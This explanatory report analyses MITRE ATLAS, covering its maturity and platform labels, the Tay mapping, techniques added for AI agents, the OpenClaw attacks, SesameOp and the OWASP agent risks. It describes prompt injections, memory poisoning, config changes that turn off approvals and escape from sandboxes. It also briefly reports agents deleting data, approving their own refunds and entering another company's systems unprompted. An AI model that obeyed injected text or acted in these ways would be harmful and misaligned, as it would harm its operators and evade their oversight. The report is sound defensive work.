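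MITRE has changed both this technique's name and its description. An older version remains in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, as *Poison Training Data*. It focuses on altering data or labels to plant a weakness that a trigger activates later. An analyst using that version might reasonably have left out an attack that only made a model worse, or one that gave it misleading feedback. The 2026 wording clearly covers both. The ID stayed the same, so an incident record should state the ATLAS release as well as the ID.

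Readers have to compare the two texts to find a change like this in a definition, because the modified date isn't enough. All 143 entries up to AML.T0090 have a modified date of either 27 May or 31 July 2026, which suggests that MITRE edited them in bulk.

The entry also has no field for its tactics, mitigations or case studies, so those links have to come from other parts of the catalogue. Because the entry has no references, a reader who wants to know which real attack justified the "Realized" label has to look through the case studies.

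### What the maturity label measures

MITRE introduced the maturity label in version 5.0.0. It describes the evidence that a technique has been used, and has three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a realistic test, for example when a "red team" of friendly attackers tried it on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a hostile actor has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI system.

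Of the 143 entries up to AML.T0090, MITRE labels 15 Feasible, 71 Demonstrated and 57 Realized. A company with little time could reasonably start with the Realized entries. The website has had a filter for them since 2026.

A single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "Realized", so the label doesn't show how often attackers use it. It also doesn't show how much harm the technique has caused, if any. Attackers can use a technique successfully and fail at the next step, and some Realized techniques are only preparation, such as setting up an account or buying hardware.

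A "Demonstrated" label shouldn't reassure anyone too much, either. EchoLeak worked on a commercial product, but there was no evidence of malicious use, which supports MITRE's "Demonstrated" label for indirect prompt injection. MITRE labels direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the prompt, "Realized".

A general technique's label can overstate the evidence for its sub-techniques. ATLAS labels AI Supply Chain Compromise as Realized, but its Hardware sub-technique as only Feasible. A chip buyer who reads only the general entry might wrongly conclude that criminals had tampered with AI hardware in a documented case.

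A few labels seem to conflict with their entries. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as "Feasible", although the description cites many real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may not have updated the label since creating the entry in April 2026. It may also be applying the definition strictly, because "Realized" requires an incident that targets an AI system, and the fraudsters targeted people. Either way, a finance department that filtered out everything below "Realized" would miss a threat it needs to know about.

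### What the platform label shows

The platform label describes the kind of system a technique applies to. "Enterprise" covers ordinary business computing, "Predictive AI" covers systems that classify or forecast, "Generative AI" covers systems that produce text or other content, and "Agentic AI" covers agents. Of the 143 entries, 96 have the Agentic label, 81 Generative, 61 Predictive and 50 Enterprise. These counts add up to 288 because an entry can have several labels.

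Grouping the entries by their exact combination of labels avoids the double counting.

| Labels | Entries | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three AI labels (11 also have Enterprise) | 52 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Enterprise only | 38 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Generative and Agentic | 29 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Agentic only | 15 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Predictive only | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Predictive and Enterprise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

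More than a quarter of the entries apply only to ordinary business computing. These include searching a victim's website for technical details, stealing stored passwords and sending phishing emails. An attacker who wants to steal a model may not need to manipulate the model itself, so existing security measures still prevent many attacks.

The count of 96 entries with the Agentic label also overstates how much of the catalogue is about agents, because only 15 of them apply to agents alone. Most of the rest are attacks that work on almost any AI system, such as poisoning its training data.

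About half of the entries in the two largest groups are Realized, compared with 7 of the 44 that apply only to generative or agentic systems. Attackers may have had less time to use these newer techniques, or victims may not have noticed or reported them. MITRE may also have learned of them from researchers, who publish demonstrations more readily than companies disclose breaches. It isn't possible to tell from the labels which explanation matters most. The proportions for the whole catalogue will differ somewhat, because newer techniques tend to have higher numbers.

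### The Tay case, step by step

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It learned how to talk from its conversations with the public. A group of users coordinated to teach it racist and offensive language, and it began using that language with other people.

PromptRiskDB's copy of the case assigns the last two steps to the tactics Persistence and Impact. The site also lists Tay under Training Data Poisoning and the Data sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise. The other assignments in this table are the closest fit to MITRE's descriptions.

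| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attackers talk to Tay on Twitter, like any other user | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) |
| 2. They notice that Tay learns from conversations and agree to exploit this | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) |
| 3. They send it offensive language over and over, using a "repeat after me" command | Persistence | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
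| 4. Tay produces such language unprompted, in front of innocent users | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) |

The label "supply chain compromise" fits the second step, although nobody broke into a supplier, because Tay's users supplied its training data. On this reading, the weakness existed before anyone typed an insult, since Microsoft had accepted data from strangers who had no reason to protect its quality.

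The third step comes under Persistence because blocking the attackers' accounts would not have removed the language from the model once Tay had learned it.

A coder might prefer Reputational Harm (AML.T0048.001) for the last step, since the episode embarrassed Microsoft. But MITRE labels that technique only Demonstrated, and the label would probably be Realized if MITRE had mapped Tay to it.

Dividing the attack into steps gives a defender four places to stop it. The first is the least promising because a public chatbot has to accept messages from the public. At the second, developers could keep new conversations out of the training data until they had checked them. At the third, they could remove the "repeat after me" command and limit how much the model learns from any group of accounts. At the fourth, they could monitor what the chatbot writes and keep an earlier copy to restore. The furniture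 retailer can go through the same four steps before launching any version of its chatbot that learns from customers' messages.

The mapping also leads to cases that a search for "chatbot" would miss. PromptRiskDB lists Tay next to a 2020 case in which somebody submitted many altered samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that family. They found that the samples had the same compile time and that somebody had used a tool to generate variants. Some variants didn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware. Tay and the virus-sharing platform both accepted data from the public, and people exploited this by sending a lot of it.

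The case study is weaker evidence about what happened inside Tay. Some of Tay's offensive messages may have been echoes, since a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything from it. Only the unprompted messages point to poisoned training data. Outsiders could read the messages but couldn't inspect the data, so a screenshot of one offensive post doesn't show whether Tay was repeating a user or had learned the language. The difference affects the repair, because removing the command would stop the echoes immediately, but a model that had learned the language would need retraining or replacement.

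### Who can add to ATLAS

Anyone can propose an addition to ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new workflows for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies. (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.) ATLAS version 5.0.0 already included a case study submitted by a user.

Much of the recent growth came through a more organised effort, the Secure AI project, which the Center started in 2024. Sixteen organisations took part, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and five banks. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project also helped produce the first "Rapid Response Report", a faster kind of analysis for major new incidents.

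These members see many attacks and have staff who can describe them, but they are mostly large companies, and some sell security products. A small shop whose chatbot has been manipulated is less likely to recognise the technique or have time to write it up. The selection of cases therefore reflects who takes part as well as what attackers do.

According to the documentation in MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the website automatically checks an uploaded case study against a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a file may contain and the form they must take. This can catch a badly formatted date but not an incorrect one. Neither that documentation nor Cunningham and Dotter's announcement explains how MITRE checks the facts of a case, who decides whether to accept it, or what happens when a victim disputes the account.

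Readers can at least partly check public cases. PromptRiskDB's copy of the Tay case links to the original sources, so anyone relying on the mapping can judge whether they support each step. This is worth doing before citing a case as proof that attackers use a technique, particularly when the company that submitted the case also sells the defence.

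## How ATLAS was extended for AI agents

An ATLAS entry for prompt injection covers how an attacker gets instructions into a language model. If the model can only produce text, a person still has to act on what it writes. An agent can carry out the instructions itself with its own credentials, and the instructions may stay in its memory after the conversation ends. Between September 2025 and July 2026, MITRE added techniques to ATLAS to cover these later steps.

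Suppose hidden text in a complaint letter gets the furniture retailer's agent to save a note saying that refunds under 500 euros need no approval. Staff find the letter and delete it. A week later, the agent consults its notes while handling a genuine complaint and pays a refund without approval. Investigators will know to look for the note if the incident record lists AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) as well as indirect prompt injection. If only the injection is listed, they will go back to the letter, which no longer matters.

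Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argues that attackers can now target an agent's tools, credentials, data and decisions. It has a commercial interest in presenting these threats as new, and some are familiar. An attacker who finds a credential in an agent's settings can use it like any other stolen credential. The bigger change is that the attacker may not need to steal the credential, because a prompt injection can get the agent to use it for them.

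### What MITRE added and when

MITRE developed the first additions with Zenity, which had already published an open-source list of attacks called the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity says the two organisations adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques for ATLAS. All 14 are in MITRE's data file, with a creation date of 30 September 2025. According to its release notes for that month, MITRE also added a form of prompt injection called "Triggered", which isn't on Zenity's list, and renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

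The dates in this table are the creation dates in MITRE's data file.

| Created | Main additions for agents |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Seven techniques and seven sub-techniques from the work with Zenity |
| 27–29 October 2025 | The Lateral Movement tactic, and six mitigations covering permissions, approvals, tool use and memory |
| 25 November 2025 | AI Agent Clickbait and three techniques that misuse an agent's tools or the data behind them, plus two more mitigations |
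| 24 December 2025 | AI Service API and the SesameOp case study |
| 28–30 January 2026 | Deploy AI Agent, Escape to Host, and the use of an agent for command and control |
| 6 February 2026 | Four case studies on the OpenClaw agent |
| 30 March 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull and Machine Compromise |
| 31 July 2026 | Three sub-techniques of tool poisoning, and a new place for poisoned tools that attackers publish |

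MITRE can create a record before publishing it. Zenity describes AI Agent Clickbait as part of the first update of 2026, although MITRE created the record in November 2025. Vectra AI dates the first 14 additions to October 2025, but MITRE's release notes date them to September. These differences matter when reviewing how a company handled an incident in December 2025, because the review depends on which release its staff could have used.

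Lateral Movement covers an attacker moving from one compromised system to others. MITRE notes that agents can be valuable targets at this stage because they often have more permissions than a standard user account. For instance, a thief who gets into the retailer's staff chat may be unable to make payments from there, but if the complaints agent takes requests through the same chat, the thief could try to use the agent's permissions instead.

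Much of this work was part of the Secure AI project, which completed a phase of its research with the April 2026 updates, according to Cunningham and Dotter. The project's more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques cover other threats to language models as well as attacks on agents. Of the entries numbered AML.T0080 or higher that MITRE had created by the end of April, 17 have only the Agentic AI label.

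The project also prepared playbooks for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Unlike a catalogue entry, a rehearsal can show whether a defence works on a particular system.

One early addition now has a different identifier. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* gives the technique's original number, AML.T0104. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has no entry with that number and lists the same material under AML.T0115.002, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools.

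MITRE's own cross-references can be wrong too. The entry on using stolen web session cookies cites AML.T0103 for the theft, but that is the number for Deploy AI Agent, and cookie theft is AML.T0113. Recording a technique's name alongside its number and release makes such mistakes easier to spot.

### What the agent techniques exploit

The main techniques fall into six groups according to what the attacker exploits. The names, numbers and maturity labels come from release 2026.07 of MITRE's data.

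| What it exploits | Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Gets the agent to store instructions or false preferences that affect later sessions | Demonstrated |
| Context and memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) | Plants instructions that affect the rest of a conversation, including for other people who share it | Demonstrated |
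| Configuration | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes settings, for example to switch off approvals, for every agent that shares them | Demonstrated |
| Configuration | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Reads keys and passwords stored in the agent's settings | Demonstrated |
| Configuration | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Learns which tools and data the agent can use, sometimes just by asking it | Demonstrated |
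| Tools and credentials | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Uses the agent's tools to search email, documents or code for credentials | Demonstrated |
| Tools and credentials | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Tampers with a data source that the agent consults through a tool | Feasible |
| Tools and credentials | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Gets data out through a tool that can send or write, such as email | Realized |
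| Tools and credentials | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Uses the agent's tools to delete data or files | Realized |
| Supply chain | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002) | Publishes a malicious tool for others to install | Realized |
| Supply chain | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Hides harmful instructions or behaviour in a tool that seems to do an ordinary job | Realized |
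| Supply chain | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Publishes a harmless component, gains users, then sends them a malicious update | Realized |
| Web content | AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | Designs a web page that lures an agent into clicking, copying or running something | Demonstrated |
| Host computer | Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | Breaks out of the agent's isolated environment into the computer beneath it | Demonstrated |
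| Host computer | Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent (AML.T0112.000) | Takes over a computer by controlling an agent that runs on it | Demonstrated |
| Host computer | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Uses the victim's own agent to fetch and carry out further commands | Demonstrated |

The newer agent techniques have somewhat stronger evidence behind them. MITRE labels 5 of the 12 agent-only entries numbered above AML.T0090 "Realized", compared with 3 of the 15 with lower numbers. But the label doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

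In July 2025 somebody added malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. The code was meant to launch an agent told to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in a release four days later, but MITRE, citing Amazon's security team, reports that a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon said the code affected no customers. The case fits both Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE labels "Realized". An incident index that records only events that caused harm would leave it out.

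### Telling similar techniques apart

Several of the techniques lead to the same indirect prompt injection by different routes. MITRE distinguishes them by who controls the source of the malicious text. The retailer's agent could read an instruction to approve a refund in any of these places:

- **A customer's complaint.** This is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), because the attacker used a channel that was open to the public.
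- **The company's refund policy, which a thief has edited.** This is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. The tool that fetches the policy works correctly, but the document is false.
- **A web page the attacker controls.** If the agent visits the page to check a product, this is Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078).
- **The output of a malicious price-checking tool.** This is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002), because the tool itself supplied the instruction.

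All four could cost the retailer the same 300 euros, but each needs a different repair. The retailer can restore an edited policy from a backup. It has to remove a malicious tool and check everything else the tool could reach. It can't stop accepting complaints, so it needs to limit what the agent may do after reading one.

MITRE has also widened the definition of tool poisoning. The older text in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes compromising harmless tools that an agent already uses. The July 2026 text also covers tools that were malicious when first published. An analyst who compares counts from before and after the change could mistake a rise caused by the broader definition for an increase in attacks.

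A case from September 2025 shows why the evidence for supply-chain attacks is comparatively strong. Someone impersonated Postmark, an email delivery service, and published a tool that let agents send email through it. The tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. It was harmless at first and reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. An update then made it send the impostor a hidden copy of every email, according to MITRE.

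This worked without the agent misreading anything. The user asked for an email, the agent used the right tool, and the intended recipient got the message. A filter that looks for malicious instructions in the agent's conversation would probably have missed the problem. Engineers could have found it by reviewing the update before installing it, or by checking the company's outgoing emails.

In the case study of AI Agent Clickbait in MITRE's data, a researcher adapted "ClickFix", a trick that already worked on people, to target an AI agent. A web page got the agent to copy a command and run it, which opened the computer's calculator. Zenity describes AI Agent Clickbait as a class of attack that does not exist in traditional cybersecurity models. This is only partly convincing, because the attack applied a known trick to a new target. Defenders need to account for that target, but they can borrow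 from what they know about ClickFix.

Searching only by the Agentic AI label misses some entries relevant to agents. MITRE labels Escape to Host and Drive-by Compromise "Enterprise", although its descriptions explain how each can involve an agent.

### Mitigations for agents

MITRE created eight mitigations specifically for agents in October and November 2025. It has also extended an older mitigation on logging to cover agents' actions, and in July 2026 it added one on limiting resources.

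| Mitigation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Log the agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identity |
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0026) | Give a powerful or shared agent only the access its task needs |
| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0027) | Never give a personal agent permissions that its user would not have |
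| AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028) | Make a shared tool follow the permissions of the agent that calls it |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029) | Have a person approve actions, with more scrutiny where the consequences are greater |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030) | Block tools or ask for confirmation once untrusted text enters the agent's context |
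| Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) | Control who can change memories, record their source and keep good versions to restore |
| Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) | Isolate tools and data sources, and start each isolated run from a clean copy |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) | Check what passes between tools, data sources and the agent, using software outside the agent |
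| Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036) | Cap repeated attempts, tool calls, parallel tasks and spending |

Some of these measures also help when there is no attacker. A spending cap could have stopped the accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The retailer could enforce its approval rule in the payment system, which would catch both a prompt injection and an agent that tries to approve its own refund.

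Restricting an agent's tools when it receives untrusted text is probably the most useful measure against prompt injection, because it still works if the model follows instructions in that text. But the restriction has to last long enough, because the instructions can be written to take effect only after a later event, a technique MITRE lists as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094).

MITRE describes a 2025 test in which researchers from the security company SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, but the instructions took effect only after the user replied again, for example to say thanks. In some versions of the attack, Gemini then deleted calendar events or controlled lights and windows in the user's home. A restriction that ended with Gemini's first answer would have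 ended too early. The retailer should therefore keep its restriction in place as long as a complaint letter, or anything the agent has saved from it, can still influence the agent.

People asked to approve an agent's actions can't carefully check each one when there are thousands, and MITRE accepts that approvals add to an organisation's costs. It recommends light supervision for minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers for the most serious ones. Approvals also fail if an attacker switches them off in the agent's settings, as happened in one of the attacks on OpenClaw.

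Logs also need protection, because attackers can edit a user's chat history to hide an attack (AML.T0092 in ATLAS). Some chat programs never show the injected text in an open conversation. An investigator who relies on a screenshot could miss the instruction that caused the incident.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists the assistant's main parts, which include the agent, a "gateway" that checks logins and routes messages, and ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills. Owners may connect OpenClaw to email, files and a command line, so it can have nearly all the features that the new techniques exploit.

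In a report dated 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined four attacks that security researchers had disclosed over the previous two weeks.

On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Some required no login, and a configuration mistake let the researcher bypass the login on others. The settings contained credentials for other services. The researcher could also give the agent instructions through its chat window, and in at least one case this led to full control of the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran.

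On 26 January, the same researcher published a skill that contained a prompt injection. When a user ran it, OpenClaw executed a command that contacted the researcher's server. The researcher used this only to warn users, but a criminal could have stolen their data.

On 1 February, the security company DepthFirst disclosed a "one-click" attack on OpenClaw users. If a user clicked a malicious link, a script in the browser stole a login token and used it to change the agent's settings. The script turned off confirmation requests and moved execution out of the container, so commands ran directly on the user's computer. The flaw is identified as CVE-2026-25253.

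Two days later HiddenLayer, another security company, showed that an attacker could use a web page to take lasting control of OpenClaw. Hidden instructions on the page made the agent run a script that added more instructions to its system prompt, the text that guides it in every future session. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

### How MITRE mapped the attacks

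MITRE broke each attack into steps, assigned ATLAS techniques to the steps and combined them in a graph. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoints".

A technique can be common without being a chokepoint, because attackers may have another way to reach the same goal. This table compares the four attacks, with entries that fit MITRE's descriptions as closely as possible.

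| Attack | Prompt injection | Tool or command execution | Agent's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Direct, through the chat window | Yes | Read, to obtain credentials |
| Poisoned skill | Indirect, inside the skill | Yes | No change described |
| One-click attack | None | Yes, on the user's computer | Changed, to remove safeguards |
| Remote control | Indirect, on a web page | Yes | Probably changed, through the system prompt |

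Execution is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint, since all four attacks depended on it. Prompt injection is a weaker candidate because the one-click attack didn't need it. Even a perfect filter for malicious instructions would have left OpenClaw users exposed to that attack, which gave the most direct access to their computers.

Four attacks are too few to show what criminals usually do. All four were demonstrations, and one researcher was responsible for two of them. MITRE calls them "critical incidents" but lists their case studies under the type "Exercise" in its data file. None has a documented victim of a malicious attack, so in the OECD's terms they are better evidence of hazards than of incidents.

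The poisoned skill is the least clear of these, because it ran on real users' computers, apparently without their knowing that it was a demonstration. MITRE reported more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, and said that the researcher had exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill seem trustworthy. A later record in MITRE's data file lists 16 different users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger figure probably reflects an easily inflated download counter, and 16 is the better estimate of how many people the skill reached in that time.

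MITRE published its report six days after the last of the four disclosures. It was apparently the first Rapid Response Report that the Secure AI project helped produce, and MITRE describes it as the first in a series on agents. Quick publication is useful when people are installing the software every day, but the report is less reliable as a reference than the catalogue. It uses the name "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" for what the catalogue calls Prompt Infiltration. It also labels data destruction through an agent's tools "Demonstrated", while the July data file labels it "Realized".

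The report claims that MITRE found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't identify them. Escape to Host, which MITRE added to ATLAS ten days earlier, has long had a counterpart in ATT&CK and applies to many kinds of software. "New to ATLAS" would be a safer description.

### What an OpenClaw user should do first

Anyone whose control panel is open to the internet should close it immediately and replace all credentials stored in the agent's settings, since a stranger may already have copied them. They should also move to a version of OpenClaw without the one-click flaw. These ordinary security measures would have blocked two of the four attacks.

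The first agent-specific change should be to limit what OpenClaw can execute, because all four attacks depended on this. Users who mainly want it to summarise messages can remove its access to the command line, while those who need the command line can require confirmation for every command once the agent has read a web page, a message from a stranger or the output of a skill. MITRE recommends restricting tools like this against prompt injection and against the theft or destruction of data through tools.

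The confirmation has to come from something the agent can't reconfigure. In February, MITRE listed mitigations for Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host as "still under investigation", so its report recommended no defence against one of the techniques MITRE considered most important. A sensible precaution is to run the agent under an account that cannot edit its own settings, on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable. This is less convenient because the owner has to make some changes by hand.

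Memory is the next priority. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from its user and output from skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date. After an attack, the owner would have trouble telling a planted instruction from a real preference. If OpenClaw recorded the source of each memory, the owner could delete everything that came from a malicious page and keep the rest. Without such records, clearing the whole memory is safer. The same applies to the retailer's agent if staff can't trace the false note about refunds.

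### SesameOp: an AI service as a messenger

In HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, the victim's own agent carried out the attacker's commands. The malware SesameOp used an AI service only to deliver commands. Microsoft's incident responders found it while investigating a case of espionage in July 2025, when the attackers had already been inside the victim's systems for several months. According to MITRE, the malware collected its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants, and sent encrypted results back the same way.

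MITRE created AI Service API (AML.T0096) to cover this method and labels it "Realized". The traffic went to OpenAI, so it could pass for normal business use. Restricting an agent's tools would not have helped, since the attackers didn't need to deceive an agent. To catch it, the victim's security team would have had to ask why that program was contacting OpenAI.

The SesameOp case study lists the "OpenAI Assistants API" as the target, although the attackers were spying on the organisation whose systems they had entered. Anyone counting attacks by target could therefore record SesameOp as an attack on OpenAI and miss the organisation that was harmed.

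## What ATLAS does not classify, and how OWASP's list of agent risks compares

ATLAS covers only attacks. All 16 tactic descriptions in MITRE's data file begin with "The adversary is". No ATLAS entry fits an accident or control incident, such as the furniture retailer's agent misreading an honest complaint and paying a refund, or approving its own refund to close a case.

Some ATLAS entries closely resemble incidents that had no attacker. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) matches the Replit deletion almost exactly, except that in ATLAS an adversary invokes the tool. An analyst who used this entry for the Replit case would record an attack that didn't happen, and later counts of attacks would include it. It is safer to write "not applicable" in the ATLAS field. This is also better than leaving the field blank, which could mean either that there was no attacker or that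 nobody checked.

MITRE recognises that agents can act unpredictably. Its entry on attackers who launch an agent inside a victim's systems (AML.T0103) notes that this also means a loss of control for the attacker. A legitimate operator can lose control in the same way, but ATLAS doesn't cover that.

As an outside victim, Hugging Face could use ATLAS or ATT&CK to describe how OpenAI's agents got into its systems, since a method of entry is the same whoever chose it. Its record of the incident should add that the "adversary" was a group of agents that nobody had told to attack.

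Tests of agents can also leave out failures that no attacker causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its 487 public records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests. An attacker triggers every test, but 92 of the records describe failures with no attacker. An agent could therefore pass all of InjecAgent and still delete a customer's database unprompted.

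### Criminals who use AI against ordinary targets

ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware and uses that malware on a hospital's ordinary computers, ATT&CK describes the attack better.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK in this way for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, extracted the methods from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observed actions across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques (apparently including sub-techniques).

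Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, usually malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered.

All 13,873 actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map. The sample also covers only one company's users, and it shows what they used Claude for rather than which attacks succeeded.

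The study did find something that ATT&CK had no identifier for, which was an agent carrying out the steps of an attack itself and deciding what to do next. One group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run much of an espionage campaign this way. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a list of techniques would make the campaign look fairly ordinary. Anthropic devised the score, and one of its three components is how much the model contributed, so a campaign in which the model did most of the work was likely to rank high.

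In the study, 84.4% of accounts used Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split in two, in April 2026. In October, version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or use it, so the gap may now be smaller. Anyone repeating the study would need to recode the old accounts before comparing them with new ones.

ATLAS and ATT&CK are also not cleanly separated. ATLAS includes Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102). MITRE cites malware that the hacking group APT28 used with a model hosted on Hugging Face as an example. An ATT&CK entry republished by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mentions prompt injections that attackers hide in emails using invisible characters.

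### Checking claims about missing techniques

Critics also argue that ATLAS omits attacks it should cover, but such claims go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, stated in a draft that ATLAS lacked tactics for lateral movement and for command and control; release 2026.07 includes both.

Command and Control dates from April 2024, so that part of the claim was apparently wrong from the start. Lateral Movement dates from 27 October 2025, a month after version 5.0.0 came out. The draft's totals match MITRE's for that version, so the draft was probably based on an old release.

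Three narrower areas are also worth checking: tool servers, the credentials people delegate to agents, and attacks that spread between agents.

| Possible gap | What release 2026.07 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | A tactic whose techniques include AI Agent Tool Invocation and the use of stolen access tokens | Covered |
| Command and control | A tactic with at least four techniques, two of which route commands through an AI service | Covered |
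| Compromised tool servers | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which explicitly includes MCP servers | Covered since March 2026 |
| Delegated credentials | Entries for stealing credentials from an agent's settings or through its tools, and for getting an agent to use its own permissions | Mostly covered |
| Movement between agents | LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), in which a prompt gets a model to repeat it so that it reaches other models | Partly covered |

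The rest is mostly about how agents trust each other. Suppose the retailer's complaints agent can ask a payments agent to issue refunds. A thief who manipulates the complaints agent may get the payments agent to act on a request that looks authorised. An analyst can record the prompt injection and the misuse of the payment tool. But none of the techniques numbered AML.T0080 or higher, which include most of the additions for agents, is specifically about one agent passing false authority to another.

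Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, looked for such gaps more systematically. They used a generative model to propose about 1,700 threats to systems in which several agents work together, had a specialist review the threats, and organised them into 193 main items in nine categories. They then scored 16 security frameworks on each item, using a three-point scale.

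OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office ranked first for the development and operation stages. The frameworks' lowest average score was 1.231, for non-determinism (an agent behaving differently under similar conditions), followed by 1.340 for data leakage. Five of the 193 threats were not covered by any framework.

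OWASP's 65.3% may be an average score divided by the maximum rather than the share of threats it covers, since the study also reports that no framework covered a majority of any single category. The scale apparently runs from 1 to 3, so OWASP's average would be about 1.96, just below the 2 that the study treats as the minimum to expect. A framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

The choice of threats also affects the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that don't arise with a single model, which favours frameworks written for agents. Some of their items aren't attack techniques. One is approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. This could harm the retailer even without an attacker, so a catalogue of attacks would not be wrong to omit it. The ranking is more useful for choosing a design checklist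 than for judging how well ATLAS describes attacks.

### OWASP's ten agent risks

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with identifiers from ASI01 to ASI10 (ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative). The last column of this table gives the ATLAS entry with the closest description. It is not an official mapping.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Closest ATLAS entry |
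|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Someone redirects the agent to a different goal | LLM Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent's credentials or permissions allow actions that they shouldn't | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is malicious or compromised | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
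| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that nobody meant it to run | Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious information stays in what the agent consults | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in part |
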